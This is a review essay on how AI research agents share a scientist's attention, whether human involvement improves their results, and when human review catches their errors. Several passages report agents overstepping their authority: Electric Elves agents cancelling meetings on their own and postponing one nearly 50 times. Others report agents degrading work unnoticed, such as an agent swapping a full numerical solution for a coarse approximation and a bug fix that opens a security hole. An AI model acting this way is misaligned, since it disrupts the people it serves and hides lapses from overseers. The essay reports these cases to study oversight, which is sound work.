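When several agents work for one scientist, their questions compete for the scientist's time, and the other agents wait while the scientist answers one. Parts of this problem are older than language models. NASA staff faced one when planning the Mars rovers' work, and a research group in California faced another when its software agents began to reschedule meetings.

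### Planning a rover's day

NASA landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity on Mars in January 2004. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* how the team on Earth wrote each rover a new plan every Martian day. The team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose observations, build the plan and prepare the commands. Scientists requested more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its energy or time would be wasted.

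A human planner on the operations team then used MAPGEN, a planning program, to fit in as many requests as possible. The scientists decided what to observe and set constraints between observations, such as taking two measurements within ten minutes of each other. MAPGEN found times that met these constraints and obeyed the safety rules, such as not moving the arm while driving. The human planner chose which requests to add and when, and scientists and mission specialists had to approve the result at a meeting.

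MAPGEN could also plan the whole day automatically. Its plans contained nearly as many observations as possible, but the planners rarely used this function. They found the automatic plans hard to follow, and so hard to defend at the approval meeting. The plans also ignored preferences that nobody had encoded. Planners instead selected a few requests, had MAPGEN insert them, looked at the result and added more. They ended up with a similar plan, but they understood it, and they had a usable version at almost any time. When MAPGEN had to move an activity, it kept the rest of the plan as close as it could to the version the planner had already seen.

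When MAPGEN couldn't fit in an observation, its explanation could involve hundreds of constraints, too many for a planner in a hurry. Scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but they couldn't tell MAPGEN that they preferred the widest spacing. Planners sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged the day, but MAPGEN didn't allow it. Even so, *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* reports that the mission was still using MAPGEN after more than two years.

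MAPGEN never asked its users for help while it planned, so it didn't have to handle unanswered questions.

### Taking a decision back

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe agents that did ask. Their research group at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves for more than six months. Each person had an agent that could reschedule meetings, order lunch or volunteer its user to give a presentation. The most difficult decision was whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user usually knew but might not reply, leaving everyone else waiting in the meeting room.

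In an early version, each agent learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make itself and which to hand over. After handing over a decision, it waited indefinitely. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself, but this caused new failures. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another generalised too far from a few examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. One agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a learned rule that didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

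The developers replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and schedule changes. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and decides for itself if it gets no reply. D stands for a schedule change. Under H(5)DH(10)A, for example, the agent would ask, postpone the meeting if it got no reply, ask again and wait up to ten minutes, and then decide for itself if there was still no reply.

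Scerri and colleagues compare strategies by estimating how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is by a given time, how much waiting harms the team, and how much disruption a schedule change causes. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected value. Because it evaluates the whole sequence in advance, it can determine that one long postponement is better than 50 short ones. Users could also forbid particular actions or require that certain decisions always come to them.

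Over several months, the agents made many thousands of choices about who should decide, and Scerri and colleagues report that these were consistently sensible. This evaluation is informal, since the developers were among the users. The method would suit an agent that runs an instrument overnight. If the signal started to drift, the agent could ask the scientist what to do, run a harmless calibration while it waited, and shut down safely if no answer came.

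However, each of these agents had its own user. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) describes many drones sharing a small number of people, but reports only initial results.

### Several agents, one scientist

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era*, argue that scientists have become dispatchers for their AI tools, and that the effort of moving information between programs, watching for failures and deciding what to retry limits how much research gets done. Their system, SCION, puts a coordinator in charge of specialist agents that read papers, develop ideas and run code. The specialists keep their clarification questions and failed attempts in separate sessions, and only summaries reach the main project record. This makes the project easier to follow, but it doesn't determine which question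 the scientist should answer first.

Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of that choice. The rule for a single question compares the value of the answer with the disruption to the scientist. When several agents share the scientist, each question also delays the agents waiting behind it.

Suppose a scientist has three agents. The instrument agent is preparing a measurement and needs the thickness of a film. The analysis agent is working on older data and needs a list of runs to exclude. The report agent is writing a summary and needs a description of its intended readers.

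The model divides time into equal periods. In each period, an agent can search the records for its missing fact, do one unit of independent work (work that doesn't depend on the fact), or wait. It can also submit a question and carry on while the question is pending. The scientist is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. A task is complete when the agent has finished the independent work and has the missing fact.

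| Cost | When it arises |
|---|---|
| Delay, w | In every period until the task is complete |
| Search, c | Each time the agent searches |
| Notification, κ | Each time the agent submits a question |
| Answering, η | Each time the scientist answers |

An urgent task has a higher w. A central controller makes all the agents' decisions and chooses which question the scientist sees, to minimise the expected total of these costs over all tasks.

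### When to search again

An agent doesn't know whether the records contain the missing fact. Let p be the probability that they do, and let α be the probability that one search finds the fact if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The denominator is the probability that the first k searches all fail, either because the fact isn't in the records or because the agent keeps missing it. If p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the results are:

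| Failed searches so far | Probability that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.17 |

Each failure is evidence that the records don't contain the fact. After three failures, the probability that they do has fallen from 80% to 33%.

Suppose an agent has finished its other work and has a question pending, but the scientist is away. It should search again if:

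q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the cost of an answer, η, and an average wait of 1/a periods at a cost of w each. If w and η are both 1 and the scientist is available half the time (a = 0.5), a successful search saves 3. The first four searches are then worth 1.20, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50 on average. If a search costs 0.6, the agent should stop searching after three failures.

This rule leaves out the notification cost because the agent has already incurred it. Before the agent asks, a high notification cost is a reason to keep searching. In an example with p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, Wang and colleagues found that the agent should ask immediately if the notification cost is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if it is 8.

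### Asking early and withdrawing the question

As the earlier single-agent example showed, an agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. The effect extends beyond a single search and a single unit of work. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the scientist in at least 88% of the settings tested.

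An agent can keep searching while its question is pending. If it finds the answer before the scientist replies, it can withdraw the question so the scientist doesn't have to respond. Some interfaces, however, make the agent stop searching once it asks.

Letting an agent withdraw questions can increase the number that the scientist answers. For example, suppose an agent has one unit of work left, the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact it needs, and the scientist is available half the time. Delay, notification and answering each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and one search settles whether the fact is there. If the agent can't withdraw a question, it should search first, and the scientist answers in 50% of cases. If it can, it should ask immediately and search only if the scientist is away, and the scientist answers in 75% of cases.

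The total cost falls only from 3.60 to 3.55. Faster completion saves 0.75 and fewer searches save 0.05, but the scientist's extra attention adds 0.75. If the cost of notification and answering doubled, the agent should search first. The case for early questions therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the cost of interrupting the scientist.

### Why a fixed ranking fails

The obvious way to order the questions is to give each one a score based on its own task, such as its urgency, and have the scientist answer the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal. Their counterexample has three tasks, which can stand for the three agents above:

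| Agent | Delay cost per period | Probability that the fact is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 4 | 0.75 |
| Analysis | 1 | 0.10 |
| Report | 0.5 | 0 |

The scientist is always available, the agents have no other work, and one search settles whether the records contain the fact. While the scientist answers one agent, another can search. The expected total costs are:

| Agents waiting | Answer the instrument agent first | Answer the analysis agent first |
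|---|---|---|
| Instrument and analysis | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| All three | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With two agents, the scientist should answer the urgent instrument agent first, although the advantage is small. Once the report agent joins, the scientist should answer the analysis agent first, even though the instrument and analysis tasks haven't changed. A score based on each task alone therefore can't produce both orders.

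This is because the report agent can get its fact only from the scientist. If the scientist answers the instrument agent first, the analysis agent's search will probably fail, and the report agent will have to wait behind the analysis agent. If the scientist answers the analysis agent first, the instrument agent will probably find the film's thickness in the records, so the scientist can answer the report agent next. On average, the report agent gets its answer 0.65 periods sooner. At 0.5 per period, this saves 0.325, which is more than the 0.035 lost by keeping the instrument agent waiting.

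### Putting a price on each pair

In principle, a computer could find the best schedule by comparing every combination of task states, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. If each task can be in 90 states, two tasks have 8,100 combinations and four have about 66 million.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy, which Wang and colleagues propose, takes advantage of this difference. It calculates the lowest expected cost of each task with the scientist to itself, and of each pair of tasks sharing the scientist. For tasks i and j:

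price of sharing = cost of i and j together − cost of i alone − cost of j alone

The estimated cost of the whole set is the sum of each member's cost alone and the additional cost assigned to each pair. In each period, the policy chooses the plan with the lowest total of immediate cost and estimated future cost. A plan specifies who searches, who works, who asks and whose question the scientist answers.

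Suppose none of the three agents can find its fact in the records, none has other work to do, and the scientist is available half the time. The average wait for one answer is two periods, so if each agent were the only one asking, the delay penalty would be 8 for the instrument agent, 2 for the analysis agent and 1 for the report agent. In each pair, the less urgent agent waits another two periods, which adds 2 for instrument and analysis, 1 for instrument and report, and 1 for analysis and report. The estimated total is 8 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 15, which equals the exact penalty when the scientist answers the agents in order of urgency.

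The policy is optimal whenever at most two facts are still missing. If only the scientist can supply the remaining facts, it is within a factor of two of the optimum. When searches can still succeed, there is no general limit on that factor. Each case can be checked individually, but this takes about as much computing as finding the best schedule exactly.

Comparing questions in pairs can miss a bottleneck. In one example, 12 identical tasks each have nine units of independent work and need a fact that only the scientist knows. Any two questions can safely wait, because the scientist could answer both before the agents ran out of work, so every pair gets a penalty of zero. But the scientist can't answer all 12 at the last moment. If the policy postpones questions whenever two plans tie, it scores 163, where lower is better and the optimum is 114. Wang and colleagues therefore break ties in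 favour of answering a question, which achieves the optimum in this example.

### Results on 864 synthetic cases

The main test covered 864 sets of three or four tasks. The sets differed in how often the person was available, how much independent work the agents had, how likely and costly the searches were, and how urgent the tasks were. The gap is the extra cost compared with the best possible schedule:

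| Policy | Average gap | Worst gap | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Plan for each agent as if it had the person to itself | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

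The savings of 18% to 31% over the three simple rules are large, but little of that comes from accounting for how the agents share the scientist's time. A policy that weighs searching against asking for each agent separately, ignoring the others, is already within 1.24% of the optimum on average. For a scientist with four agents, that simpler policy would usually be good enough.

The prices become more useful as the number of agents grows. In simulations, the saving over the policy that ignores other agents rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Agents in a large group should search more, because a successful search also frees the person to help another agent.

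How well a simple rule works depends on the person's schedule. Asking the most urgent question first had an average gap of 6.3% when the person was always available, but 60.1% when they were available a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking did worst when the person was always available, because it delayed questions they could have answered at once.

These cases come from the model itself, so they show that the policy solves the model's problem well, but not that the model describes a real workplace.

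### A procurement test with real agents

Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents do the work. Each agent was given four suppliers and had to choose the cheapest one that could deliver within a maximum time, which the agent didn't know. It had two units of independent work: extracting the current quotes from a list and calculating the total costs. A search returned six documents, most or all of them decoys, such as an outdated requirement or a draft. A script played the manager and always gave the right answer. The agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol.

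Each setting had ten sets of four tasks. The average costs were:

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Ignore other agents | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

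The pairwise policy clearly beat the policy that ignores other agents only when the manager was rarely available and searches had a high cost. In that setting, a first search had a 24% chance of success. For one agent alone, success would save 4.5, so a search was worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5. But if another agent was also stuck and waiting for the manager, success would also save that agent 4, making the search worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04. The pairwise policy made an average of 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set, while the other policy made no searches and asked four questions.

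The average saving in this setting was 11.2%, but the standard deviation across the ten sets was 27.2% because the cost depended mainly on when the manager was available. Ten sets are too few to establish the size of the saving, although the model predicts a similar 9.4%.

The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times, recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the requirement. However, the documents had clear labels such as "draft" and "approved", which a laboratory's old notes rarely have.

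### Where research differs from the model

The controller needs p, α and a in advance. A laboratory might estimate how often the scientist is available, but it would struggle to estimate how likely an old notebook is to explain why somebody excluded a run. Moderate errors did little harm on average. In tests on 144 four-task sets, errors such as halving p or misjudging the scientist's availability by 0.2 raised the average gap from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, though the worst gap reached 10.26%. When the policy underestimated availability, ignoring the other agents worked slightly better than evaluating the pairs. An agent that hasn't noticed it is missing information is a bigger problem, because it won't queue a question.

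The model's assumption that every answer and successful search is correct is also risky in research. An agent setting up a GEOS simulation, for example, might copy a permeability from the wrong kind of rock. The model would count this as a successful search, and the agent would withdraw its question. The model also doesn't let an agent proceed on a guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong, which is often sensible when a simulation takes little compute. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the model to allow for both errors and guesses.

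Each task in the model lacks exactly one fact, and its agent knows this from the start. The tasks in HiL-Bench had three to five gaps, and most became visible only after work had begun. An agent that has received one answer may therefore soon rejoin the queue with another question. In research, one answer can also help several agents, but the model treats the missing facts as unrelated. For example, if the scientist tells the analysis agent to exclude a faulty run, the report agent may need the same information.

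Scientists may also prefer to answer questions in batches. The model allows one answer per period and assumes that availability in each period is independent of the last. In practice, a scientist may check on the agents at nine in the morning, answer six questions in a row, and then leave for the laboratory. The agents should then have their questions ready before nine, and the exact order matters less as long as the scientist answers them all.

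Scientists may find even a good order hard to accept if they can't see the reason for it. Adding a minor report task can move an urgent instrument question down the list, which would look like a mistake to anyone who hadn't done the calculation. MAPGEN's planners avoided its automatic plans partly because they couldn't explain them. Nobody has tested whether scientists would follow the pairwise policy's order. The model also leaves out the time scientists spend reviewing finished work, which is part of the same working day.

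## Does human involvement give better results than full autonomy?

Answering an agent's questions, approving its plans and taking over its steps takes a scientist's time, which is worthwhile only if the research improves enough to justify it. Few studies have compared the same agent with and without a person, and several of the best-designed ones concern programming or office work, not science.

### What a fair comparison needs

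A fair test compares a person working alone, an agent working alone, and the two working together. Researchers need both solo conditions to tell whether the person and the agent each contribute anything to the joint result. All three conditions need the same tasks. The two with an agent also need the same model and the same amount of computing, since an agent that runs for twice as long may do better for that reason alone. The researchers should record how much time the person spends. The judges shouldn't know which condition produced a result, because people who have spent an hour steering an agent may rate its results generously.

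Emami and colleagues put the trade-off into a simple model:

U = CA − CD

U is the team's overall utility. CA, the collaboration advantage, is how much better the team performs than its best member would alone. CD, the collaboration disadvantage, is the added burden of working together, including the scientist's mental effort and the computing used for messages.

Suppose judges give a scientist's own analysis 60 points out of 100, the agent's 70, and their joint analysis 78. CA is then 78 − 70 = 8. If we deduct 5 points for the scientist's involvement, U is 3 and the collaboration is worthwhile. If we deduct 10, U is −2 and the agent should work alone. A study that only compared the scientist with and without the agent would report a gain of 18 points in both cases, but would not show whether the agent should work alone. Emami and colleagues call that weaker result human augmentation, meaning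 that the AI system helps the person but might have done just as well without them.

In practice, a scientist's time and a paper's quality are hard to measure in the same units. Three-arm studies are also expensive and hard to reproduce, so Emami and colleagues would start with surveys, case studies and cheap proxies, and run the full comparison only if the early results are promising. Researchers could estimate CD, for example, by having a language model judge how concise the agent's questions are and by measuring how much a person changed the agent's draft. They could estimate CA by having a stronger model play the scientist.

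A model may be a poor judge of collaboration, though. *Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 professionals working with AI agents on problems from their own jobs, then asked several models to predict each professional's satisfaction from the recordings and other records. The correlation with the real ratings was 0.38 for GPT-6 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models predicted high ratings too often, so they would probably miss many collaborations that went badly.

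### Five minutes of guidance after 50 experiments

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes one of the most direct comparisons in research. The task was to improve a small language model by training it on pairs of answers, each labeled with the better answer. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 changed the training script, trained the model for about ten minutes, and kept or discarded the change based on an automatic score. The score measured how often the trained model matched the labels on pairs it wasn't trained on. An untrained model scores 0.5 by definition.

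The agent worked alone for eight hours and ran 50 experiments, five of which failed before starting. It reached 0.508 once but couldn't repeat the result. Its final recipe scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training.

A researcher then opened a new session with the same model, gave it access to all the results, and asked it to review them and propose something the first run hadn't explored. The model suggested LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and kept only the training pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The result scored 0.628, and a version with more added weights scored 0.648. The researcher's guidance took about five minutes.

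About 300 people then compared answers from the different models without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 1,507 judgments:

| Recipe | Automatic score | How often people preferred it to the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Default recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2–61.0) |
| Agent's final recipe | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2–60.8) |
| First guided recipe | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6–74.2) |
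| Second guided recipe | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9–67.9) |

Only the two guided recipes clearly beat the untrained model. It is less certain that they beat the unguided recipes, since the second guided recipe scored only 7.6 points higher than the agent's final unguided one, and that difference could be due to chance.

The guided session also had the advantage of starting with the results of 50 experiments, so the study supports adding a little guidance after a long autonomous run but can't show how guidance would work in place of one. Prolific didn't test a fresh session that received the same results and an automatic instruction to take stock. The omission matters because the researcher's prompt contained no expertise. It didn't mention LoRA or any other technique, and a script could have sent it every ten experiments. The agent had listed LoRA as a possible direction early in its run but never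 tried it, much as the architecture agent ignored its own note about changing course.

The result is good evidence that this agent was bad at reassessing its work, but weaker evidence that only a person could have prompted it to do so. Prolific also sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human input matters. It acknowledges that this was one run on one task and calls it a case study, not a controlled experiment.

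### More control over research agents

In an earlier comparison from 2025, Agent Laboratory reported that papers from its co-pilot mode, in which a person gave feedback after each subtask, were better than those from its autonomous mode. The agents ran on models from 2024, and the people may have been correcting mistakes that current models no longer make, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

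More control doesn't necessarily bring more benefit. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, had 54 researchers from the sciences and humanities develop research proposals with a team of agents. Each researcher used one of three versions:

- With low control, the researcher entered keywords and chose and adapted a starting idea, and the agents did the rest.
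- With medium control, the researcher could also choose which literature to focus on and adjust sections of the proposal through prompts.
- With intensive control, the researcher could edit everything and respond to the agents' evaluation of their own work.

The researchers' ratings of how well the system supported their creativity did not rise steadily with the level of control. The low-control and intensive-control versions helped in different ways and demanded different kinds of effort. Participants said that generating ideas felt easy, especially with low control, but that the ideas were of mixed quality and they thought less deeply about the proposal. They also reported spending more effort checking ideas and making sense of the system.

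These are mostly the participants' own reports, so they can't show which version led to the best research. Expert ratings of the proposals might not have shown this either. *Beyond Autonomy*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, reports that language models' ideas seemed more novel than experts' ideas at the proposal stage but lost this advantage after implementation.

The study also had no fully autonomous arm, because even the researchers with low control chose an idea. *Towards an AI Fluid Scientist* (2025) calls one of its modes fully autonomous even though a researcher first picks one of five hypotheses. Agents then plan, run and analyse fluid experiments in repeated cycles. Comparing that mode with a more supervised one would measure the effect of additional human decisions, not the effect of human involvement compared with none.

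*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology system with two modes. The semi-autonomous mode pauses when findings conflict, when the question could mean several things, or when the possible next steps are incompatible. The autonomous mode runs for up to 20 cycles without stopping. The paper doesn't compare the two modes, and it tests only the data analysis component, without human participants. That component correctly answered 48.8% of the open-answer questions in BixBench, a set of computational biology problems.

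Some of the agent's errors suggest where a person could have helped. In one problem about small RNA molecules in patients' blood, it consistently answered two questions correctly when they named the statistical corrections to use. It usually failed two others that left out choices such as how to treat missing values and which version of a t-test to run. Weidener and colleagues suspect that the expected answers depend on unstated conventions. If so, one sentence from the scientist who wrote the questions might have been enough, though the team didn't test this.

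### Results from programming and office work

The only one of these comparisons with all three arms concerns programming. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, recruited 45 experienced programmers and gave them tasks that combined unclear requirements with a lot of tedious coding. The pass rates were:

| Who did the work | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| Person alone | 18.89% |
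| Both | 31.11% |

The collaboration advantage is 12.2 percentage points, before subtracting any costs. But Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to require collaboration. They accepted a type of task only if a standard coding agent solved at most one of 20 test versions and every leading model they tried solved at most one of ten others. They also added repetitive work and time-sensitive scoring to put people working alone at a disadvantage. The study shows that people and agents can solve more of these tasks together, but it can't show how common such tasks are. Newer models may also solve some of them alone.

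For ordinary professional tasks, whether human involvement helps seems to depend on the person's skill at working with agents. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired 93 workers with AI agents on tasks from the workers' own fields, such as law and banking. They also ran some of the agents alone on the same tasks, with instructions written by an AI researcher, and had two AI judges grade the results. Workers in the top quarter for skill at working with agents beat the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in 27%.

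That gap is probably overstated. Shao and colleagues estimated each worker's skill from the scores in these same sessions, about four per worker, so workers who happened to have good sessions were more likely to end up in the top quarter. Even if all 93 workers had been equally skilled, the top quarter would have won more often than the bottom quarter. A better test would estimate skill from some sessions and compare results in the others.

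Two other findings don't depend on that sorting. Workers who sent the agent more messages didn't score noticeably higher (a correlation of 0.05). Workers in whom the researchers observed more good habits in using AI tended to score somewhat higher (0.26), but the number of habits accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

Agents that did well alone didn't always do best with people. Google's Gemini CLI had the highest average score of the three agents tested alone, 79.4 out of 100, but ranked last of the five agents that people worked with. Claude Code had the lowest solo score, 77.2, but ranked second with people. The solo scores are close, so the reversal is only weak evidence, but a laboratory that wants a supervised agent can't simply choose the one that does best in autonomous tests.

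Shao and colleagues cite *Collaborative Gym* (2024) as earlier evidence that collaboration produces better results than full automation, though they consider its tasks much simpler than real work. Participants planned trips, analysed tables of data or wrote literature surveys with an agent. They rated the final result themselves, so the judging wasn't blind. In one experiment, participants first took turns with the agent and then repeated the work without having to take turns, so practice could account for part of any improvement.

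The professionals whom Hayati and colleagues recorded used 66% of the agents' contributions unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. The study had no agent-alone arm, so it is unknown whether these modifications and rejections improved the final work. People who did more work in parallel with the agent tended to be less satisfied with the collaboration, though the relationship was weak. One possible explanation is that coordinating parallel work takes effort, which is part of CD.

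| Study | Work | Scientific research? | Person alone | Agent alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Machine-learning papers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prolific | Training a language model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, after the agent's run |
| Liu and colleagues | Research proposals | Yes | No | No | Yes, at three levels |
| Weidener and colleagues | Biology | Yes | No | One component | No |
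| *Collaborative Gym* | Travel plans, data analysis, literature surveys | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | Programming | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues | Professional tasks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hayati and colleagues | Professional tasks | Mostly not | No | No | Yes |

None of the four purely scientific studies tests a person working alone, so none can measure CA. Two compare an agent with and without human guidance, and in both the agent did better with guidance.

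### When the team does worse than its best member

Research on human-AI collaboration in general is less favourable. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI systems together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to Weidener and colleagues, the combination tended to do better at creating something and worse at making decisions.

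For example, suppose an agent gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right and a person would get 70. The person reviews the agent's decisions and overrules 20 of them, correcting six errors but replacing 14 right answers with wrong ones. The team gets 90 + 6 − 14 = 82 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the agent alone. The person's changes help only if more than half of them are correct, which is difficult when the agent is usually right.

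In creative work, a person can add ideas to what the agent has produced instead of choosing between two answers. The researcher in the Prolific study did this in a very general way by asking for something new. This may be why the meta-analysis and that study reach different conclusions. If so, scientists should spend more time suggesting directions and less time approving routine choices, but nobody has tested this in science.

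The meta-analysis averages over experiments that predate current agents, and its result doesn't always hold. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data on 667 people and found a significant benefit from people and AI working together, after accounting for each person's ability and the difficulty of the tasks. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives got better results when working with AI, but not when working alone.

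Poor team results may also be partly due to the agents. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (2026) reports, based on case studies and simulations, that leading agents often underperform when work takes many rounds of conversation. Emami and colleagues add that researchers have had more incentive to work on autonomy than on collaboration. A team may therefore do poorly because little effort has gone into designing it.

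### The case for leaving the agent alone

Autonomy is most attractive when a program can check the result. The agent can then try many times and keep whatever passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an agent solves a problem in 20% of its runs, each run costs $20, and an hour of a scientist's time costs $100. One run with an hour of help then costs as much as six runs without it. The chance that at least one of the six succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The scientist's hour is worth paying for only if it raises the chance of success in the one run from 20% to more than 74%.

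This assumes that a program can recognise a correct result and that the attempts are independent. Without such a program, the scientist has to read all six results, which could easily take longer than helping with one attempt. The attempts may not be independent, because an agent that misunderstands a request may misunderstand it in the same way every time, and six simulations at the wrong Reynolds number are no better than one.

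Automatic checks also weaken one of the main arguments against long autonomous runs, that small errors accumulate. Weidener and colleagues cite a calculation in which each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result. Over 100 steps, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But if tests let the agent find and fix 80% of these errors without human help, the chance falls to about 18%. This only works if the tests detect the errors that matter.

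Human supervision is also hard to scale. An agent can work through the night and a laboratory can run many of them, but a scientist can supervise only a few, which is why Sun and colleagues want agents with better judgement. Weidener and colleagues put the price of a paper from Sakana AI's original AI Scientist at about $15. Even a short expert review costs more than that, though the low price saves little if nobody can rely on the paper.

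Designing for human control doesn't guarantee better results either. Users found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat interface but rated it no more useful, and ResearStudio achieved its high GAIA score without human intervention.

### What AI companies report about their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

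In an index of automation published the same month, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, so the figure doesn't measure full autonomy.

These figures show that people are still involved and that agents are taking on more of the work, but not whether the involvement improves the results. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that succeeded. Suppose staff intervene in 60 of 100 tasks and 40 of those 60 succeed, while 30 of the other 40 succeed without intervention. Then 57% of the successful tasks (40 of 70) involved intervention, even though the success rate was lower with intervention (67%) than without it (75%). Intervention could still have rescued many of the tasks that succeeded with it, because staff presumably intervene more often in tasks that are going badly. To find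 out whether it helps, OpenAI would have to choose at random which tasks its staff could help with.

Anthropic's index measures who leads the work, not how good the work is. The index could rise because Claude has improved or because staff have given it more tasks that suit it. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings. Both companies sell agents, so outsiders would need to see the tasks and the rating method before relying on the exact figures.

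### Which tasks benefit from a person

Emami and colleagues expect the drawbacks of human collaboration to outweigh its benefits when a program can verify the agent's work or when training data is plentiful, as in protein structure prediction. They expect collaboration to help most in long, open-ended projects, in work that infers a hidden structure from limited observations, and in work whose output is a theory, a theorem or a paper that an experienced person can judge quickly. These expectations come largely from case studies. In one, a complexity theorist used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a result over eight rounds of prompts. The theorist noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work and corrected a wrong assumption in a lemma. Emami and colleagues think the same process would probably have failed, or produced a misleading paper, without an expert.

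For work with a reliable automatic check, such as making a program faster without changing its output, the agent should probably run alone and make several attempts. But the check has to measure what the scientist wants. In the Prolific study, models trained with the agent's own recipes scored slightly below the untrained model on the automatic measure, but people slightly preferred them. The second guided recipe had the highest automatic score, but the ranking based on all the human judgments placed the first guided recipe above it.

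The evidence for involving scientists is stronger when the request leaves out something only they know. In tests by Pu and colleagues, all five models solved more of the incomplete tool-use tasks when they could ask questions. The user was simulated and the tasks weren't scientific, but an agent can't work out which of two reasonable studies an engineer wants just by doing more computation.

The Prolific study suggests that brief guidance at the right moment can help an agent choose a direction in open-ended research more than hours of further experiments would. A laboratory could first schedule an instruction for the agent to review its progress, which costs almost nothing, and bring in a scientist if the agent remains stuck. The meta-analysis is a reason not to have a scientist approve every routine decision that the agent usually gets right.

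None of these comparisons covers physical experiments with scarce samples. The argument for requiring human approval in those experiments is based on the harm a mistake would do rather than on any measured improvement in the science.

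## When does human review catch an agent's errors?

A checkpoint guarantees only that the run stops. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, give the example of an agent that fixes a software bug. The fix may work but open a security hole, or remove a feature that had nothing to do with the bug. To catch this, a reviewer has to look at the right part of the work, recognise what is wrong with it, and still be able to stop or reverse it. A rough formula is:

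chance of preventing harm = s × r × a

Here s is the chance that the reviewer sees the layer containing the error, such as the code, the raw data or the sample. Then r is the chance that they recognise the error once they see it, and a is the chance that they can still act on it.

Suppose an agent has replaced a full numerical solution with a coarse approximation, as GPT-5 did in the fusion study. Suppose also that the expert opens the code in half of all reviews, recognises the substitution in 80% of those, and is then in time to act in 90% of cases. The review prevents harm 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of the time. Opening the code in every review would double this to 72%, while recognising the substitution every time the code is opened would raise it only to 45%.

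### Errors beneath a clean report

In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people guided a coding agent but could see only its programs' output. The agent never completed a full task with this feedback, but it began to converge on working solutions when the feedback included information about the code.

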